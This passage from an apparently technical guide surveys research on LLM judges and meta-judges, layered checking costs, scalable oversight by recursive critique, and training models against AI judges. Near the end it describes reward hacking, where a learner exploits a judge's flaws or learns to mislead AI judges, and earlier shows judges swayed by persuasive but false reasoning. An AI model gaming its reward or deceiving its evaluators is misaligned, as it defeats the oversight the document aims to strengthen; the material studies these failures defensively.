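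Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies. A warning to ignore earlier results removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 messages, but did not reduce the shift when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased that shift from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier score out is safer than either remedy.

A meta-judge has to know the verdict to check whether the reasons justify it. Hiding the verdict field also achieves little if the meta-judge sees the whole rationale, which usually reveals the verdict. One solution is to use two calls. In the first, the meta-judge gets the source documents, the answer and one claim from the rationale at a time, and marks each claim true or false. In the second, it gets the verdict and the claims it marked true, and decides whether those claims are enough to justify the verdict.

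### What to ask the meta-judge

The question put to the second model can matter as much as the choice of model. The three models in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* rated most explanations of denied requests as correct, but two of them did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. One case shows why asking about correctness misses so much. A family is ineligible for public housing because its assets are above the limit and because it owns a suitable home. The explanation mentions only the assets. That reason is correct, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

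When an explanation that could lead to approval was paired at random with one that could not, the first had the higher correctness rating only 56% to 62% of the time.

These were explanations of rule-based decisions, but an operator can adapt the question about approval to a judge's failing verdicts by asking, "If someone fixed exactly the problems described in this rationale, would the answer deserve to pass?" The table applies this question to invented rationales for failing the 12 April answer in the refund example.

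| Rationale | Fix | Would the answer deserve to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| "The last day is 2 April, not 12 April." | Change the date to 2 April | Yes |
| "The answer does not greet the customer by name." | Add the name | No |
| "The policy allows 14 days, so the last day is 17 March." | Change the date to 17 March | No |
| "The answer is inaccurate." | Nothing specific to fix | Can't tell |

Only the first rationale passes. A question about whether the rationale is true would also have let through the second and fourth.

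When an answer has several serious faults, a rationale that names only one of them fails the new question. That is the right result if someone will use the rationale to repair the answer, but it is too strict if the operator only wants to know whether the verdict has a sound basis. In that case, it is better to ask whether the named fault would be enough by itself to fail the answer. Passing verdicts need a different question, such as whether the rationale covers every requirement in the grading instructions.

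Asking several questions in one prompt can also change the ratings. When GPT-6 Luna rated the overall quality of each explanation right after answering the question about approval, it rated the useful explanation higher in 94% of pairs. When it rated quality in a separate call, this fell to 89%. The earlier question seems to have helped it detect what was wrong, so an operator who compares wordings should test each one in its own call.

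### How readily models accept reasoning

A meta-judge also has to resist a persuasive rationale. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested a similar situation by asking judges whether short factual answers were correct, with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one test, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and only 23.2% were correct. As a judge, Qwen3-8B passed 57.8% of them when it saw only the answers and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate barely changed, from 44.0% to 41.2%.

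The results changed when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, so the earlier results may not mean that stronger judges are safe. The next table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge passed, calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, with reasoning |
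|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Weak reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 find errors, but reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 led it to accept most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible even when it was wrong. The judges are from 2025 or earlier and had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a current reasoning model may be harder to mislead.

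The judges also reacted to features of the reasoning that were irrelevant to whether the answer was correct. Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of these answers were correct. Putting the same statements at the end had a smaller effect on GPT-4o, which then passed 39.2%. A meta-judge could similarly accept a false rationale because it reads well, or reject a sound one because it is untidy.

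Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, tested models as meta-judges. In one scenario, a patient's dose was raised from 15 mg to 20 mg six weeks ago. An AI assistant now proposes 25 mg and says to return to the previous dose, which it correctly gives as 20 mg, if there are side effects. A judge objects that the record lists 15 mg as the "previous dose". The meta-judge should reject this objection, because 20 mg is the dose before the proposed change. In two other versions, the assistant gives 15 mg and the judge is right to object, but explains why clearly in only one of them.

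Six models were tested at various effort settings on all three versions of ten such scenarios. They rejected between 0% and 100% of the mistaken complaints. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all of them at two settings, though it had helped write the test. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected none of them, and it rejected most of the valid complaints. Its balanced accuracy was 0.16, whereas accepting every complaint would score 0.5. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.2 reached 0.94.

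Using a different model could cost less than raising the effort, however. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.97 at low effort for $0.003 per check, about a twentieth of what GPT-5.2 cost at its highest setting.

The judge's complaints also included labels, such as the error category "hallucinations" and a statement that the problem was a genuine error. Ekekezie reran the test without these labels. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, by 4 to 12 points, in 4 of the 21 combinations of model and effort, and fell significantly in none. An operator can remove such labels along with the first judge's score.

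### A meta-judge at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-judge that Netflix used to develop and monitor a working system that writes short explanations of why a member might like a title. A judge passes or fails each explanation on three criteria. When an explanation fails, the model that wrote the explanation receives the judge's reason as an instruction for its next attempt, so a wrong reason would misdirect the rewrite even if the explanation deserved to fail.

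People labelled about 900 explanations and wrote a reason for each one they failed. The meta-judge reads only the explanations that both the people and the judge failed, and decides whether their reasons agree. Another model then rewrites the judge's grading instructions to correct the wrong verdicts and the mismatched reasons.

On one criterion, rewriting the instructions from wrong verdicts alone made the judge much worse at catching bad explanations, so the original instructions were kept. Including the mismatched reasons as well improved the judge. On a second criterion, including the mismatched reasons helped the judge catch more bad explanations but also made it fail more good ones. The two methods did equally well on the third criterion, which had little room for improvement.

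To test the meta-judge, trained raters marked whether the two reasons in each of 300 pairs agreed, and the meta-judge matched the raters 98.6% of the time. Kong and colleagues point out that comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation, so this figure does not show that the judge is as accurate. They built the judge and the meta-judge on the same family of models, so the two may tend to make the same errors. They don't report how many pairs the raters marked as agreeing. If 95% were, a meta-judge that always reported agreement would have matched the raters 95% of the time.

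Each week after the launch, at least three people labelled each of about 300 explanations, and the system raised an alert if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. It raised no alerts during a five-week test with tens of millions of members. However, the weekly reviewers found recurring faults that the agreement figures did not show, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

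### Testing a meta-judge before relying on it

A useful test includes plenty of rationales that the meta-judge should reject. An operator can build one as follows.

1. Collect 100 failing verdicts that people have confirmed as correct, and have a person write down the deciding reason for each.
2. Prepare three rationales for every verdict. One gives the deciding reason, one describes a fault that the answer doesn't have, and one makes a true but irrelevant complaint. Keep their length and tone similar. If a model writes them, use a different one from the meta-judge and have a person check them.
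3. Add some wrong verdicts with persuasive rationales. Otherwise, the test can't show whether the meta-judge stands up to a judge that is wrong.
4. Show each rationale in a separate call, without the judge's score, confidence or error labels. Run the whole set twice to see how many marks change at random.
5. Calculate the acceptance rate for each kind of rationale separately.
6. Repeat the test with a false earlier mark in the prompt. If many marks change, make sure that no such information reaches the meta-judge in use.
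7. Have people mark 100 real rationales without seeing the meta-judge's marks. Prepared rationales may be easier or harder to mark than real ones.

The invented results below compare two questions on the 300 rationales from the second step.

| Meta-judge | Deciding reason: accepted | False reason: accepted | Irrelevant reason: accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked "Is this rationale correct?" | 96% | 20% | 88% | 0.71 |
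| Asked whether fixing the complaint would earn a pass | 90% | 12% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The first question catches false reasons fairly well but misses most irrelevant ones. The second question rejects a few more good rationales, which may mean those answers had another serious fault.

The operator can also use these rates to correct the meta-judge's totals, using the first section's formula for correcting a judge's pass rate. Suppose the meta-judge with the second question accepts 85% of the rationales for real failing verdicts. It accepts 90% of good rationales and rejects 89% of bad ones, so the estimated share of good rationales is (0.85 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.89 + 0.90 − 1), or about 94%. This estimate is accurate only if the meta-judge has the same error rates on real rationales as in the test. If the bad rationales in real use are mostly persuasive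 and false, the meta-judge will reject fewer than 89% of them.

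## Deciding how many layers of checking to pay for

A meta-judge makes mistakes too, so an operator could pay for a third model to check the second, and a fourth to check the third. The operator could also run the first judge again on the same answers. A second run could catch errors in the answers that the first run missed, whereas checking the judge's rationale tests whether the errors it reported are real.

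*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a proof and a judge lists its errors and gaps. An optional step reviews the list and deletes mistaken complaints before the model revises the proof. The system accepts a proof only if the judge passes it in all five runs. The pipeline solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models from that year.

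Huang and Yang did not measure what each kind of check contributed, but the five passes need the review because each pass is another chance to object wrongly to a sound proof. If a judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound proofs, and its mistakes are independent, a sound proof has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of drawing at least one objection in five passes. If the judge wrongly objects to 20%, the chance is 67%.

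### What each layer adds to the bill

Let a judge's verdict cost 1 unit. Each further layer reviews a share *s* of the checks in the layer below, and each review costs *r* times as much as one of those checks. With *n* layers of review, the total cost per verdict is

1 + *sr* + (*sr*)² + … + (*sr*)ⁿ

If *sr* is below 1, this approaches 1 / (1 − *sr*) as the number of layers grows. Otherwise it grows without limit.

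| Share reviewed | Cost of a review relative to a check in the layer below | Total, one layer of review | Total, two layers | Total, endless layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 times | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| 25% | 3 times | 1.75 | 2.31 | 4.00 |
| 100% | the same | 2 | 3 | no limit |

If each layer reviews 10% of the verdicts from the layer below, at triple the cost per verdict, all the layers together add at most 43% to the cost of the original judging. The first layer of review accounts for 30 of those 43 points. Later layers add little to the cost because they cover few verdicts: out of 10,000 original verdicts, the first layer reviews 1,000, the second 100 and the third 10. If the operator draws these samples at random, about nine tenths of the original judge's errors never reach a reviewer. The operator can therefore use the chain to measure how reliable each layer is, but it corrects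 few errors.

The same calculation applies to human review. If a human review costs 100 times as much as an AI verdict, reviewing 1% of verdicts doubles the total cost, and reviewing 5% multiplies it by six.

Each layer also repeats some of the work of the one below. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) describes the same repetition in scientific papers, where an author organises an argument once but everyone who checks the paper has to reconstruct that organisation from the prose. Ma proposes that authors publish a separate map of their claims, evidence and assumptions.

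A judge can save later checkers some work by quoting the passages that support its reasons. For example, if finding the relevant passages accounts for $0.03 of the $0.05 cost of a check, and quoting them adds $0.01 to the cost of each rationale, the quotations save money only when more than a third of the rationales get another check.

### Why extra checkers stop finding errors

In the next invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and no available checker can detect 10 of those errors. Each checker independently misses 20% of the other 90. Each also wrongly objects to 5% of the 900 good answers. Checking all the answers once costs $50, and an answer is rejected if any checker objects to it.

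| Checkers | Errors left | Extra errors caught | Cost per extra error caught | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 72 | $0.69 | 45 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 14.4 | $3.47 | 88 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 2.9 | $17 | 128 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 0.6 | $87 | 167 |

In general, *k* checkers leave

*B* + (*W* − *B*) × *m*ᵏ

errors, where *W* is the number of wrong answers, *B* the number in the shared blind spot, and *m* the share of the other errors that one checker misses. More checkers shrink only the second term.

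The operator can't discover *B* by comparing the checkers. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice, but with two checkers this method estimates only the number of visible errors. Each checker catches 72 errors and both catch the same 57.6, so the estimate is 72 × 72 / 57.6 = 90. The operator would conclude that 3.6 errors were left, when there are 13.6.

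Each added checker also increases false rejects, but the rule for combining objections affects them more than the number of checkers does. The next table adds two other rules to the same example. In one, an answer fails only if two of three checkers object. In the other, a meta-judge reads one objection for each rejected answer, at $0.05 apiece, and confirms 95% of the true objections and 20% of the false ones.

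| Rule for rejecting an answer | Cost | Errors left | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two checkers objects | $100 | 13.6 | 88 |
| Either of two checkers objects and the meta-judge confirms it | $109 | 17.9 | 18 |
| Any of three checkers objects | $150 | 10.7 | 128 |
| At least two of three checkers object | $150 | 19.4 | 7 |

The meta-judge adds only $9 to the cost because it reads 174 objections instead of 1,000 answers. It removes four fifths of the false rejects but results in about four more errors. A third checker whose objections all count would cost more than five times as much and create another 40 false rejects.

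Theoretical work on networks of checkers must also assume something about blind spots. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) describes a network of people and language models that exchange claims. In the model, true claims can drift into false ones, and a false claim's source can repair it or another member can detect it. Gutiérrez concludes that giving each false claim even a small chance of outside review moves the network to a state where true claims dominate.

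Suppose, in a simplified version with invented rates, that 5% of true claims become false in each round and sources correct 10% of false ones. The share of false claims then settles at 5 / (5 + 10), or 33%. If other members detect and correct a further 10% of false claims per round, it settles at 5 / (5 + 10 + 10), or 20%. But for claims that no member can recognise as false, the share stays at 33%.

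### How much real errors overlap

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repeated attempts share an error. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted professional tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each, and the researchers compared the attempts on 1,692 points from the marking rubrics. All ten attempts agreed on 917 points, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong.

All ten attempts were wrong on about 18% of the points. If each attempt were wrong half the time and the errors were independent, all ten would be wrong on only 0.1% of points. These were attempts at a task rather than verdicts, but a judge built on the same model may well share many of the errors.

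Disagreement was more useful. At least one attempt gave the correct value on 74% of the disputed points, but the most common value was correct on only 47%. A vote would therefore have discarded many correct values that a check against the source files might have recovered.

Their system, VeriHarness, uses the same model to check the attempts against the files. One part investigates disagreements, and another looks for evidence against values that all the attempts agree on. The second part never overturned a correct shared value, but it left many shared errors in place. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

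A stronger judge accepts fewer wrong answers but can raise other costs. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested systems in which a cheap model answers a question and a judge decides whether to send it to an expensive model. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 12% of wrong answers were accepted when the answering model had 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% when it had 14 billion. Better models make fewer errors, but their errors seem harder to spot.

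On harder mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the questions to the expensive model, although only 39% of the answers were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about 15% of the correct answers. Most of the saving from using a cheap model to answer the questions was lost.

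Changing the task can sometimes expose an error that repeated review misses. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, a system that proposes possible errors in each part of a proof and then tests each one separately, found an error while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped develop OSVerify and write the proof, and this is one selected case, so it shows only that this can happen.

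### Critiques of critiques

Checking a critique may be easier than writing one, because the critique already identifies the important steps. If so, checking a critique of a critique could be easier still, and people could supervise work they can't assess directly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators.

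At the lowest level, people answered multiple-choice exam questions and explained their answers. At the next level, another person read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A second-level critic read two of these critiques as well as the two answers, and a third-level critic read all of this plus two second-level critiques.

A third-level critique therefore takes seven pieces of work, including the critique itself. The researchers compared it with votes that took the same amount of work, such as a vote among seven separate answers or among five critiques of the same two answers.

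| | English reading | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Critique | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Second-level critique | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Third-level critique | 67.2% | 93.8% |
| Vote among seven answers | 57.0% | 85.9% |
| Best vote with the same effort as the third level | 63.3% | 91.2% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but much of the gain came from the extra work. Each exam had 64 questions, so the third level's lead over the best vote amounts to about two questions. Across five exams, the second level beat a single answer by an average of 16 points, a vote among five answers by 4.5, and the best vote at equal effort by only 1.4.

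The third level was no more useful on average when people checked AI work. Qwen2.5 models answered harder questions and wrote the lower-level critiques, and a person gave the final answer.

| AI work under review | Person answers alone | Critique | Second-level critique | Third-level critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
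| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four settings and raised it in the fourth, so the average fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 64.1%. People did much better with AI answers and critiques than without them. But the models' own second-level critiques were right 61.9% of the time on average, so the person at the third level added only about 2 points.

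Models gained little from critiquing their own answers and critiques in this way. On questions that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, its third-level critiques beat the best vote at equal effort by 0.2 to 1 point. Splitting the results by whether the two original answers were right makes the reason clearer.

| The two original answers | Critique right | Second-level critique right | Third-level critique right |
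|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When both answers were wrong, the model almost never reached a correct one at any level. When only one was right, it did little better than chance. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages are out of date, but the same pattern could recur on any task where a model's judgment is close to chance.

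Voting doesn't make a judge like this reliable either. If a judge picks the better of two answers 55% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts is right 57% of the time. At 50%, voting makes no difference, and at 45%, a majority of three is right only 43% of the time. An operator should therefore measure a single judge on labelled items before pricing any added layers.

### What extra checks bought in tests from autumn 2026

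*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested OSVerify on mathematical proofs. The goal was to reject as many bad proofs as possible while rejecting at most 5% of good ones, since experts would read whatever passed. One part of OSVerify searches the whole proof and smaller pieces of it for possible errors. Another part, the validator, classifies each possible error 16 times as unreal, minor or serious, and a proof fails if any one error gets enough "serious" votes.

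The comparison was a vote among 16 judgments of the whole proof. Both methods used gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately weak model.

| Share of bad proofs rejected | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

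Increasing the number of judgments from 16 to 64 did not close the gap and barely changed the vote's results on the Putnam and research problems. Rejecting a proof after a single objection was usually worse, because in five of the six combinations of model and test set it nearly always exceeded the 5% limit.

Fewer bad proofs mean less work for the experts. The number of proofs they must read for each good one that they find is

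1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *f*))

where *p* is the share of proofs that are good, *t* the share of bad proofs rejected and *f* the share of good proofs rejected. If 5% of proofs are good and 5% of those are rejected, the results on research problems imply 13.8 readings per good proof with the vote and 9.4 with OSVerify.

On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof. The validator accounted for nearly half of them, so checking the complaints roughly doubled the token use. OSVerify still made better use of its tokens than voting did. With a budget of about 128,000 tokens per proof on the Putnam problems, it rejected 86% of the bad proofs, compared with 41% for voting.

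These results are somewhat inflated, because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. In a stricter test on the Putnam problems, they set the thresholds on 100 other good proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 bad proofs and 2 of 50 good ones, while the vote rejected no proofs, good or bad. The validator also can't confirm errors that haven't been proposed. On Hard2Verify, it was already confirming nearly all the errors it could, and about 15% of the bad proofs still passed.

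*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared using an independent critic with asking a coding agent to recheck its own work. The critic was a separate, low-cost model that could run its own tests. In two of the four designs, it also received a record of how the agent had worked. The table covers seven agents on two benchmarks, and the costs include the repairs that followed each check.

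| Extra check | Terminal-Bench: gain | Terminal-Bench: added cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | SWE-bench Verified: added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the agent's work and tell it to continue | 2.1–6.0 points | 60–76% | 4.1–6.2 points | 48–56% |
| Independent critic | 5.9–9.5 points | 13–25% | 3.9–6.6 points | 0–4% |

The researchers then added more critics or more rounds of review on Terminal-Bench. One review raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 62.7%. A second round raised it to 65.6%, but two more rounds raised it only to 66.1%, a gain that could be due to chance. Four critics in a single round reached 65.8%, and the whole run cost 33% more than with one critic. Four rounds cost more than four critics because the agent had to revise its work after each round.

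Compared with a single attempt, VeriHarness raised the average score over five benchmarks by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Claude Opus 4.8. Voting among the same ten attempts raised it by only 0.3 and 0.8 points. A simpler checker with the same tools, but without VeriHarness's instructions, raised it by 3.5 points with both models.

Choosing the best attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and applying the corrections cost about three times as much. These figures exclude the cost of producing the ten attempts. Zhang, Han and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten typically cost about $40. Checking is therefore fairly cheap for an operator who already has several attempts, but if they have to be generated first, most of the money goes to generation.

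### What can end the chain

Another model's opinion would itself need checking, but running a test can settle a specific dispute. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in log files. It ran some tests and declared the task finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. That failure confirms the objection without a third model. A passing test is weaker evidence than a failing one, because it covers only the cases someone thought to try.

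A formal proof gives more assurance because a small, trusted program checks every step. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement it proves matches the original question. Liu mentions a dispute over such a match in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force, which came with about 230,000 lines in the proof language Lean. Comparing the formal statement with the question usually takes far less work than checking the proof, so an expert's time is better spent on that comparison.

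Experts make mistakes too. When Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, they found that 5 of the 42 proofs that expert annotators had labelled valid were invalid, and another expert confirmed this. One of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist. It can still be sensible to stop checking once an expert has given a verdict, but where a mistake would have serious consequences, the expert should also have to name the evidence for the verdict.

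A random audit estimates how many errors all the layers together have missed, though it can't show whether any particular unchecked answer is right. The checkers' own figures can't provide this estimate. In a training experiment by Rajput and colleagues, the system's error rate stayed at 3% according to the judge's figures, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

Audits are less effective at removing errors. In a simulation by the same researchers, a system that learned from its corrections ended with an error rate of 25%. Randomly auditing 40% of items reduced this only to 22%, while using four judges instead of one reduced it to 14%. However, the simulated judges had independent blind spots, and real models with similar training may not.

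### A stopping rule

Another layer is worth paying for when

*E* × *L* > *c* + *F* × *l*

where *E* is the number of extra errors it catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, *c* the cost of the layer, *F* the number of extra false rejects and *l* the loss from each. In the example with 1,000 answers, let an uncaught error cost $10 and a false reject $1.

| Checker | Value of the extra errors caught | Cost, including extra false rejects | Worth paying for? |
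|---|---|---|---|
| First | $720 | $95 | Yes |
| Second | $144 | $93 | Yes |
| Third | $29 | $91 | No |

The third checker would be worthwhile only if an uncaught error cost more than about $31. If a meta-judge overturns correct rejections as well as false ones, *E* and *F* can both be negative, and the same inequality applies.

The operator has to measure *E* and *F* on labelled answers, because the formula with *m* assumes independence. The checkers should run in the order planned for real use, so that each one gets credit only for errors that the earlier ones missed. A checker that scores very well alone may add nothing if it finds the same errors as the first. The test should also include alternatives of equal cost, such as a vote, a single judge with more reasoning effort, or one layer with access to the source documents.

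When a layer fails this test, the operator must still choose whether to stop or try a different kind of check. To decide, they can rerun one of the existing checkers on the known errors that got past every layer. In the example, a fresh run would catch 51% of the errors left by one checker, but only 21% of those left by two and 5% of those left by three. A low figure means that most of the remaining errors lie in a shared blind spot, so another pass by a similar model will mostly miss them. If those errors are costly enough to pursue, the money should go on executed tests, better source documents or an expert.

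## Using judges and their rationales in training

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train another model, the learner. The learner writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and a program adjusts the learner so that it writes more answers like those that scored well. A training run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

A judge's bad reasons do more damage in training than in an evaluation. Suppose a judge tends to prefer answers with bulleted lists. In an evaluation, this leads to a wrong verdict only when the worse answer has the list. In training, lists earn a higher reward, so the model learns to add them everywhere, whether or not they help. Researchers call this reward hacking. The judge may then make far more errors than it did when the operator tested it.

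In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a learner first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the learner already produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. By this rule, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is more urgent than one that appears in 0.5% of answers and gets past it 90% of the time.

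### Two judges with similar accuracy

Lai and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy predicts how well it trains a learner. They used two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B had much higher spurious correctness.

Both runs trained Qwen3-8B with the same settings. For each prompt, the judge compared Qwen3-8B's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The reward was +1 if Qwen3-8B's answer won and −1 if it lost or was much longer than the fixed answer.

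The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the learner's test scores collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the learner's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction-following and conversation rose from 53.9 to 59.1.

One such pair of runs shows that judges with similar accuracy can have very different effects on a learner, but it doesn't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. RRM-32B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-14B and was trained specifically for judging, so the two differ in many ways besides their rationales. Lai and colleagues also show only one run with each judge.

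Theory suggests other possible causes. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when several behaviours earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch a learner abruptly from one to another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a learner improves slowly, even with an accurate judge, if the judge gives nearly the same reward to all of its answers, and that different learners may need different judges. Slow learning would better explain a run that stalls than one in which the reward rises and quality falls.

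Lai and colleagues also found that, across the seven judges they used for training, the learner's final score correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which the judge had both the right verdict and the right reasons, but at only 0.37 with the judge's accuracy. Most of this difference comes from the RRM-32B run. For the other six judges, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.90 and 0.81 respectively, which is weak evidence that reasons matter more than accuracy.

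### Training the judge on verdicts and on reasons

Developers often train the judge as well, usually by rewarding it for correct verdicts. Three studies compared this with also rewarding it for good reasons. One is by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, and the most recent is *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure on HelpSteer3 | Before this training | Reward for verdicts only | Reward for verdicts and reasons |
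|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues: accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Lai and colleagues: spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Wang and colleagues: rationale consistency | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Chen and colleagues: accuracy | 72.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
| Chen and colleagues: match with human criteria | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: accuracy on single criteria | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |

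In all three studies, training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. For the 14B judge that Lai and colleagues trained, the share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, although accuracy rose. The effect isn't universal, because the spurious correctness of their 8B judge on HelpSteer3 fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. All three studies trained Qwen3 judges and used HelpSteer3, so they are not fully independent.

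The combined rewards work differently. Lai and colleagues gave the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict was right and a meta-judge passed its rationale, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for reasons:

*R* = *V* × (1/*h*) Σ *P*(*k*) × *m*(*k*)

Here *V* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and *h* is the number of human reasons in the key. *m*(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise. *P*(*k*) is the share of the judge's first *k* reasons that match.

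Suppose the key has four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. If the verdict is correct, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the same two reasons came second and fourth, it would be (1/2 + 2/4) / 4 = 0.25. The formula therefore favours judges that put the important reasons first. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero in both cases.

Wang and colleagues also found that after training on verdicts alone, the share of rationales that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the share was below 0.1%. Checking an answer against the prompt's requirements is hard, and a judge rewarded only for its verdicts gains little from doing it if an easier method is right about as often.

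The combined reward also improved verdicts. The larger of the two judges that Wang and colleagues trained scored 82.0% on JudgeBench with the combined reward, compared with 75.7% with the reward for verdicts alone.

Chen and colleagues had the judge list criteria, compare the two answers on each one, and then give a verdict. A separate checker also compared the answers, one criterion at a time, and the judge earned a reward for agreeing with it. The checker never saw the judge's verdict, so the judge couldn't earn this reward by making every comparison favour its chosen answer. The checker also stayed fixed during training, which kept it from becoming more like the judge.

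Better reasons seem to make a judge more useful for training, but the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, the learner averaged 59.4 with the 14B judge trained on verdicts alone, about the same as the 59.1 it averaged with the untrained judge, even though the verdict-trained judge had higher spurious correctness. The learner averaged 61.7 with the judge trained on both verdicts and reasons.

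All of the learner's improvement over its starting point came from the three tests of general conversation. With that best judge, its scores on the other five tests fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. At least one of the three conversation tests, Arena-Hard, relies on an AI judge. Wang and colleagues also tested their learners on Arena-Hard, where the combined reward raised the creative writing score from 62.0% to 69.1%. On the harder general prompts, the gain was only about 2 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

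### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

A high score from an AI judge is weak evidence if training has taught the learner to mislead such judges. This happened in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). They used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, some with a reasoning trace and some without. They then used these judges to train three learners with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

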